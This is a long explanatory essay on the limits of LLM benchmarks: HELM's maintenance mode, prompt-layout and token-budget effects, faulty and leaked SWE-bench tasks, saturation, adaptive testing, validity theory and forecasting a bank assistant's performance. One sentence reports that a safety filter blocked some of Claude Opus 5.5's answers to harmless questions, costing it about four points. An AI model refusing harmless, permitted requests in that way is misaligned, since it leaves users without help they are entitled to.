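On June 1, 2026, a little over four months after the MedHELM paper appeared online, the whole HELM project went into maintenance mode. Under HELM's policy, the code and leaderboards stay online, and volunteers maintain them when they have time. The volunteers will still fix significant bugs and accept well-known models and scenarios into the software, but they won't add new features. Anyone can still run HELM on a new model, but no new evaluations will be added to the official leaderboards.

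Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes HELM's evaluations as "continually updated over time", as a living benchmark is meant to be. The leaderboards are no longer updated. They show how models up to mid-2026 performed, so a bank choosing among newer models can't look those models up there.

Running the software may not fill the gap for long. According to the policy, tests may break as companies change their interfaces or retire models. If a retired model served as a test's judge, scores from its replacement are not strictly comparable with the old ones. Bedi and colleagues had invited outsiders to submit models, which the team would test on MedHELM's 14 private benchmarks before publishing the results. If the policy also applies to MedHELM's leaderboard, nobody outside the team can produce a complete new result.

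Some of the tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, and even an active team would have had to replace them. Stanford AIMS Lab, which reuses HELM Safety's published responses from 81 models, marks three of the five benchmarks as saturated: *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*.

Other organizations publish parts of what HELM combined. The industry group MLCommons runs AILuminate, which tests models' responses to over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (insideHPC, 2024) reports that the models' developers did not see the prompts or have access to the judge in advance. Scale AI has separate leaderboards for skills such as mathematics and Spanish, with a margin of error for each score, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. A bank that wants the accuracy, calibration,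 robustness and safety of one current model would probably have to collect the figures from several publishers, who may have used different prompts and versions of the model.

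## Experiments that change the test and keep the model fixed

Publishers use different prompts and settings, which would hardly matter if scores depended almost entirely on the model. Researchers can check how much such choices affect scores by retesting the same model with one thing changed, such as the layout of the questions, the number of attempts or the computing budget.

### Layout and wording

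"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) tested OPT on the same HellaSwag questions in two multiple-choice layouts. Each question gives a short text and four possible endings. OPT scored 79.1% when each ending was in a separate prompt, but 30.2% when all four were in one prompt, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

One of these scores suggests that OPT has decent common sense, and the other suggests that it has almost none. OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it could probably recognize a plausible ending but not answer a multiple-choice question. HELM's standard prompts don't remove this effect, so a bank should test models with the prompt layout its own software will use.

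Today's chat models have had far more training on exam questions, but small changes to a question can still make them answer incorrectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange an image. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, compared with 11 out of 324 on the family's other three prompts.

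When one of the twelve best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of the four prompts. But Kelly and colleagues did not compare layouts, so their results can't show whether any current model would lose 49 points as OPT did. Some variants also have a different answer from the original and may simply be harder.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each model. The usual score is the share of right answers. Their stricter score, which they adapted from tests of AI agents, is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each. For a prompt with c right answers out of six, they calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right:

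P = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, so one wrong answer cuts the prompt's score to one third. Each family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts, and the overall score is the average over all the families.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
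| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try and by 29 points over 16 tries. About four of those points came from a safety filter that blocked some of Claude's answers to harmless questions.

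If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always failed. A bank that reran an identical test on such a model would get almost the same score each time, and would find new failures only by changing the questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

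These figures don't apply to everyday use. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it, so the test overrepresents questions that models find hard. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter less in a text chat. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the stricter measure.

The experiment also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested people on the variants or more than once. Four people tried each original prompt, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If their mistakes were random, someone that accurate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

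At a low reasoning effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell by only three points, to 94.9%, but its stricter score fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's scores barely changed. A bank that chose the cheaper setting based only on single-try accuracy could miss a large loss of consistency.

### Computing budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied token budgets more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens per task than usual, with the same software around every model. The budget covered everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning.

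| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

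A low score on Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath can therefore mean that the model ran out of its token budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only twelve of its problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, even though the usual budget is small.

The gains are also larger than a user would see. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and for most benchmarks the task counted as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

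This generous scoring makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do with a model, or for programming tasks where an automatic check can reject bad answers. It makes less sense for a bank's customer, who gets one answer and usually can't tell whether it is right.

Scores also depend on how a tester divides the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget solved 61%. A question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than three points.

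Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though they didn't always need fewer tokens. A benchmark with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much models have improved.

Readers often can't correct for this because publishers leave out the details. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards described their tests. They found that 69% didn't state a token limit, 77% didn't state a time limit, and 93% didn't state a limit on the number of turns (rounds of action and response). Some of those tests may have had no such limit, but readers can't tell. A bank also has its own limits, since customers won't wait an hour for a reply. The most useful score for the bank comes from a test run under the limits its assistant will have.

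### Faulty and leaked questions

Giving a model more attempts and tokens can't make up for a test that marks right answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, had this problem. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and automatic tests check the model's repair. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older one. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised others to stop too.

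Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

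The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, and comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement on the leaderboard may therefore have come from faults in the test.

However, some models passed faulty tasks because of contamination, meaning that their training data included test material such as the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

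OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained as a result. To measure that, a developer would have to train two similar models, one with the test material and one without. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older programming benchmarks, in which models did 32% to 62.5% worse on the problems least similar to their training data than on the most similar ones. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easier and also appear more often online.

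OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice too within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

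The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The broken tasks may also help explain why extra tokens added so little on SWE-Bench Pro.

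Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. He proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits, the unstated requirements in its tests and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. These disclosures would help a buyer more than a new benchmark with unknown faults.

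### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample and a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.26 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, in each direction.

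A tester comparing two models can usually measure the difference between them more precisely than this, because both models answered the same questions. In a paired comparison, the tester compares the results question by question, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores.

Suppose model A gets 820 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 800. If the tester treats the scores as coming from two separate samples, the two-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone was right on 20. The standard error of the difference is then:

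SE = √((q − d²) / n)

Here q is the share of questions that exactly one model got right (0.06) and d is the difference in accuracy (0.02). The margin of error falls to about 1.5 points, so A is probably better. The paired comparison requires no extra testing, but it uses each model's answer to every question, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

Both formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. Four variants of one puzzle contain less information than four separate puzzles, so Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole families of variants. The margins also exclude errors caused by bad layouts, leaked questions and wrong answer keys, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce those errors.

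### When a benchmark stops separating the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that testers can no longer tell them apart. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites scores of 91.3% for a Claude Opus model and 90.4% for Qwen Plus on the science test GPQA. On a harder version, the two models were more than 20% apart.

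Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each one and divided it by its standard error, which gives a ratio R. Their index is:

Saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high.

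The count of 29 is less trustworthy than the order of the benchmarks because it depends heavily on one choice. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a 1,000-question test counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scored 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scored 74%, the index would be 0.72. The ordinary formula gives that six-point gap a margin of error of only 3.7 points, and a paired comparison would probably give an even smaller one. When they used the true number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same category.

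The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. If the top five models all scored about 20%, the benchmark would count as saturated, even though it could still measure a lot of progress.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and size are the best predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The evidence on age is modest. The share of benchmarks that were highly saturated was 43% among those from the past two years and 55% among those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

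They also found that benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones, and advised against relying on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. The advice is still reasonable, because models can saturate a hidden test just by improving.

### Fresh, hidden and adaptive tests

The main ways to deal with leaked and saturated benchmark questions are to keep adding new ones, to keep some secret and to match the questions to the model.

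LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems and records the date of each, so a tester can use only problems that appeared after a model's training ended. The model can't have memorized those problems, though its developer's next version might have. Problems from different months may differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the latest set doesn't prove that a model is worse. New problems can also have faults, so someone has to keep checking them.

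*Humanity's First Exam* relies mainly on secrecy. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. The public sample ranks models almost exactly as the full set does (a correlation of 0.97), so outsiders can approximate the full ranking themselves. But they can't check the private answers. Such checks matter because the team's own audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, for reasons such as ambiguous wording and wrong answers. Running the test through a company's interface also weakens the secrecy, because the company then receives the questions.

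Adaptive tests choose different questions for different models. Wang and colleagues call their version Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that puts a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty β on the same scale:

Probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

When a question's difficulty equals the model's ability, the model passes half the time. Such questions are the most useful for measuring ability, because the information in one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so a question the model passes half the time gives about as much information as 13 questions it passes 98% of the time.

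To build the scale, Wang and colleagues tested nine open models 40 times on every question. They kept the questions that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated each question's difficulty. When testing a new model, the software picks each question to be the most informative given the answers so far. This can shorten testing considerably. An earlier adaptive method they cite, Fluid Benchmarking, needed only a fiftieth of the usual questions on MMLU.

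The main addition is a way to extend the scale when a new model is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models. A search program takes a simple request and adds complications, such as a length limit or a role-play story, until the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer the new questions, which places those questions on the existing scale. As expected, in tests on the reference models themselves, the program found harder questions for stronger models.

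Wang and colleagues also tested five other models in four categories: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Seven of the 20 results fell outside the range of the reference models, where quick estimates were often poor. On refusing harmful requests, the quick test put Falcon-H1R-7B at 4.91. The full set of questions lowered the estimate to 3.60, and adding new questions near the model's limit lowered it to 3.28. On a question of difficulty 3.28, a model at 4.91 would pass 84% of the time, compared with 50% for a model at 3.28.

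Extending the scale much further would be difficult. According to the formula, the nine reference models would pass a question of difficulty 3.28 between 2% and 10% of the time. They would almost always fail questions hard enough for a far stronger model, so their answers would provide little information about how hard each question was. None of the nine is among today's leading models, so testers would probably need stronger reference models to measure those.

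Adaptive testing can prevent scores from bunching at the top, and newly written questions reduce the risk of contamination. Neither method removes errors made by the model judges that grade answers in three of the four categories.

These methods also mostly keep the form of the test the same. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of single questions without tools. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation's test of resistance to pressure has several turns, but the user's messages follow a fixed script. If a bank tested its assistant this way and the assistant asked which card had failed, the scripted customer would send the next message without answering.

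## What can be inferred from a benchmark score: measurement theory

Even if a test has a correct answer key, fresh questions and a small margin of error, a bank still has to decide what a high score means. Measurement theory, which psychologists developed for tests of qualities such as intelligence and personality, deals with which claims a score supports.

Salaudeen and colleagues start by asking whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as the share of last month's messages that a model labels correctly. A construct is an abstract quality, such as understanding what customers want, and a tester can measure only signs of it. A supplier may advertise a construct, such as reasoning, when the bank mostly needs to know about a criterion, such as how many disputes the assistant will resolve.

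### Construct validity and its parts

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case where it was missing. An image classifier detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognize chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which appeared in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by over 20%. A language model could similarly pass a test of identifying fraud reports by recognizing the word "stolen", if most of the reports contained it.

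Specialists disagree about how much the term "construct validity" covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it for every kind of evidence that a test measures the right thing. Salaudeen and colleagues treat it as one of five forms of validity, because a test that reliably predicts a useful result is worth having even if nobody agrees what ability it measures. The bank needs much the same evidence under either scheme.

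A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. Banking77 has no label for mortgages, so it can't cover all the work of a bank that sells them. The bank could check for gaps by listing the kinds of request in its chat logs and matching each one to test items. Such gaps can be large. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of what clinicians wanted from AI with the medical benchmarks then available. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted had no benchmark.

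A test can also measure abilities it wasn't meant to measure, as HELM Lite did when it marked correct answers wrong because they contained extra words. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow a format separately, or letting the model try again, so that a formatting error isn't mistaken for a failure to understand.

Criterion validity is the extent to which scores agree with a separate, trusted measure. A bank could test five models on real customer chats and record how often customers come back within a week with the same problem. If the models with higher benchmark scores have fewer returning customers, the benchmark has some predictive value for that bank. But customers who give up also don't come back, so the bank may count some failures as successes.

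External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. A model that labels tidy English sentences well may do worse with messages that a bank's customers type on their phones just after a rent payment fails. The bank could check by repeating the test with different wording and different groups of customers, or by giving randomly chosen customers one of two versions of the assistant.

When the claim is about an abstract ability, correlations between tests become more important. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning that its scores shouldn't correlate too strongly with scores on tests of other qualities. The safety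 benchmarks that "Safetywashing" found mostly tracked general capability have a problem with discriminant validity.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a tester always has to consider content and external validity, but that the need for other kinds of validity depends on the claim. If a bank tests a model on fraud reports and claims only that it can sort them, the test must cover the range of reports the bank receives and resemble the conditions of actual use, but the bank needs no theory of language understanding. If the bank instead uses a public science test to predict how well the model will sort fraud reports, it also needs evidence that performance on the two tasks is correlated. It needs evidence about understanding itself only if it claims that the model understands its customers.

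The fifth form, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on a score. If the bank ties a supplier's bonus to a test, the supplier has a reason to train for that test.

### How well benchmark designers support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks provide evidence of this kind. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini then removed those that were clearly off topic, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

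One main reviewer coded each article by answering a list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the sorting. The table shows how many benchmarks lacked features the team regards as good practice.

| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
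| No definition of the quality to be measured | 21.8% |
| A definition, but of a contested or unclear concept | About 37% |
| Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Items taken only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |

(For contested definitions, the paper's own figure is 47.8%, but that is a share of the benchmarks that have a definition, which makes about 37% of the total.)

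Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Another 27.0% relied partly on data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that aren't obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how the model handles large numbers.

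These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages also count how often designers skipped a recommended step, which doesn't establish how many benchmarks are invalid, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never explain why. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of those that buyers see most often.

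The team makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality to be measured.
2. Measure only that quality.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the test is valid.

Bean and colleagues illustrate their checklist by applying it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's designers realized that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead let every model answer with an expression that the scoring software evaluates. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more explanation before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. A supplier could use the same checklist to document a customer-service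 test, and a buyer could reasonably ask to see the completed checklist.

### The objection to general benchmarks

Critics have for years disputed the claim that a benchmark measures something as broad as reasoning. In the 1960s, benchmarks were standardized reports that compared computers on specific tasks, so that buyers didn't have to weigh up every feature of every machine. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers later stretched the idea too far by treating a few datasets as measures of general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but finds many oddly chosen rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

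Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, which its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators chose its tasks by collecting 30 proposals from colleagues and filtering them, partly by practical concerns such as licensing and file formats. Raji and colleagues object that this produces a collection of tasks that researchers found interesting, with no theory of which skills understanding requires. Doing well on all of them therefore shows that a model can do those tasks, but not that it has a general understanding of language.

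Raji and colleagues object to calling benchmarks "general", though they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. Their objection applies only partly to HELM, because its designers began with a list of uses and published what they left out, so readers can see the limits of its coverage. Adding more scenarios still wouldn't make HELM cover every real-world use, and a bank would still have to check whether the benchmark covered its own work.

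Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. One common complaint is that people treat the result of a single evaluation as a measure of a model's general ability. Critics want repeated tests over longer periods and in real conditions, partly because people change how they use a system and systems interact with one another. Even simple repetition is uncommon. In one study the review cites, at most ten of 24 prominent benchmarks came with repeated runs or a statistical significance test.

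The review is a good guide to the criticisms of benchmarks but not to how serious each one is. Its search started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed the citations in both directions and kept works mainly about problems with benchmarks, so few of the works it covers will defend them.

### The case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers the most developed defense of benchmarks, though he accepts most of the criticism. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable. He also wants to explain why the field made so much progress with such flawed tools. His explanation, in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), is that the main scientific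 product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the scores themselves.

The best evidence that model rankings hold up better than scores on new data comes from image recognition. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection called CIFAR-10. On the new ImageNet test, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A buyer relying on the old scores would have overestimated every model's accuracy but still picked one of the best.

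In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt used noisy material from the web to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier designs were similar in size to those on ImageNet.

However, both experiments compared models trained for the same task on the same data. *ImageNot* trained every design on the new dataset before testing it. A bank usually compares finished language models whose developers trained them on different and largely undisclosed material. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt acknowledges that this threatens the rankings, because a worse model may have had training better suited to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo,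 Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such training may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Training on similar exercises is enough to cause this, even if no test questions leak.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when they are meant for similar skills. The team compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which for any two benchmarks is:

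τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.52 between benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, on average. Disagreement is probably more frequent for a bank choosing among a few models of similar strength, because the 76% includes easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

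Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means agreement on about 88% of pairs. This supports Hardt's view that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. But the new ranking shows how good each model could become with training, so it would suit a bank that plans to train a model on its own chats. Zhang and colleagues still consider ordinary testing useful for a bank that will use a model without further training.

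A bank that uses a model to serve customers may not mind if the model scores well because of practice, as long as the practice also helps it serve those customers. Practice in sorting banking queries would probably help, but practice in multiple-choice exams might not.

### When a ranking is enough for a buyer

Koyejo compares the two uses of a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a certificate, which has to show that a system is good enough to use. In interviews he cites, all the practitioners used benchmarks to compare models. Those in academia generally thought public benchmarks were good enough for tracking research. Those working on products or policy often found benchmarks, including ones they had built themselves, inadequate for important decisions.

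A bank may need only a ranking to cut a list of twenty models to three. A mistake at this stage does little harm, since the bank will test the three anyway and can go back to the list if they perform poorly. The ranking should come from tasks like the bank's own, with models set up the way the bank would use them, and the gaps between scores should be larger than the margin of error.

Deciding whether to launch a model requires knowing how well it performs, not just how it ranks against others. Suppose a bank's assistant may miss at most 5% of fraud reports. If the top-ranked model misses 12% and the others miss more, the bank shouldn't launch any of them, even though the ranking is correct. To know the miss rate before launch, the bank has to forecast it for its own customers from a test score.

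### From a test score to a forecast

The simplest forecast takes the success rate for each type of request and weights it by how common that type is in production traffic, the real requests that a deployed system receives:

Forecast = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of production traffic of type i, and sᵢ is the model's success rate on that type in the test.

Suppose half the queries in the bank's test are routine and half are about disputed payments. The model gets 95% of the routine queries right and 60% of the disputed ones:

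0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

But customers with routine questions may find the answers in the app, so that 80% of those who write to the assistant have a disputed payment. The forecast is then:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

The forecast differs from the test score because the test had a different mix of requests, not because the model has become worse. The bank may have chosen an even split to get enough disputes to measure. If the test had 500 queries of each type, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points for the test score and about 3.5 for the forecast, because the forecast depends mostly on the 60% figure, which is less certain.

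The mix can also change which model is best:

| Model | Routine | Disputed | Score on the test | Forecast for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 67% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Model B overtakes Model A once disputes make up more than 60% of the traffic. A ranking holds for every mix of requests only if the leading model is at least as good on each type. The bank therefore needs separate results for each type even if it only wants to rank the models, and a leaderboard with one number per model doesn't provide them.

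The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first, coverage, is that every type of request in production is also in the test, which is a matter of content validity. The second, stable rates, is that the model succeeds as often on each type in production as it did in the test, which is a matter of external validity.

If coverage fails, the bank can still calculate a range for the true rate. Suppose that 10% of requests are about the accounts of customers who have died, which the test left out, and that the other 90% have the mix above. Those 90% contribute 0.9 × 67%, or 60.3 points. The missing type could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the true rate is between 60.3% and 70.3%. The range would be wider if the missing type were more common.

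The success rate for a type of request can change even if the model and its software stay the same, because the mix of easier and harder requests within that type can change. The 60% for disputes might average 80% on stolen cards and 40% on arguments with shops, in equal numbers. If three quarters of real disputes are with shops, the rate for disputes falls to 50% and the whole forecast to 59%. Splitting disputes into two types would fix this, but each split leaves fewer test queries per type. A random sample of the bank's own past messages avoids much of the problem, since it has roughly the right mix at every level of detail. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling at all.

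### Where the forecast breaks down

Some changes that come with a real product can make the forecast unreliable even when the test uses a random sample of past messages. In a conversation, for example, a customer might write "yes, the second one". This makes sense only after the assistant has listed some payments, so a test of single messages can't cover it.

The bank could add a scripted conversation before each test message, but then it is doubtful that the assistant's success rates would be the same in production. The script contains a sensible list of payments, whereas in production the assistant has to write that list itself and may get it wrong. Suppose a dispute takes three steps, and the assistant gets each one right 90% of the time if the earlier ones went well. It would complete all three in only 73% of disputes, although it would score 90% at every step in a test with perfect scripts.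 Experiments with simulated conversations have measured such losses. The assistant also affects the mix of messages it receives, because a vague reply leads to follow-up messages that a clear one would have prevented.

Tools and filters mainly affect the stable rates. If the model labels 95% of routine requests correctly, the lookup that follows works 98% of the time and a filter lets 97% of good replies through, about 90% of customers get the right reply, provided the failures are independent. But a tool can also improve results, since a model that can look up the payment may resolve far more than 60% of disputes. The bank therefore can't tell from a test of the bare model whether its forecast is too high or too low. Coverage also suffers once the assistant can act, because a request to freeze a card requires a decision that no labeling test includes.

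The effect on the forecast depends on how users adapt. If more people bring disputes to the assistant because they hear that it handles them well, only the weights on the request types are out of date, and the bank can recalculate the forecast from recent traffic. If customers learn that typing "fraud" gets them to a person faster, more of the messages that look like fraud reports will be about something else, and the old success rate for that type will no longer apply. Fraudsters who look for wording that gets around the identity check create a type of request that wasn't in the test, so coverage fails too.

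The largest gap opens when success means a result in the world, such as a refund that arrives. The test measured how often the model was right, so its rates can't stand in for how often customers get their money back. The two are related as follows:

Solved = right × (solved if right) + wrong × (solved if wrong)

Suppose the assistant is right in 67% of cases, and 80% of customers get their problem solved when it is right. When it is wrong, 30% still do, because they telephone the bank instead. Overall, 63.5% of customers then get their problem solved. The test measures only the first figure. The other two depend on the bank's procedures and on what customers do next, so the bank has to get them from user trials or its own records.

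Measuring more qualities, as HELM does, doesn't fix these problems if the test items stay the same. The bank could forecast calibration errors, unfair drops in accuracy and toxic replies separately, weighting each by type of request as before, but every forecast would depend on the same two assumptions. Robustness tests help a little, since altered items show whether the success rates hold up under typos or a change of dialect. But if the bank measures all seven qualities on 1,000 single messages, it still has no data on what its assistant does after freezing the wrong card.

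## Simulated conversations and agent tasks

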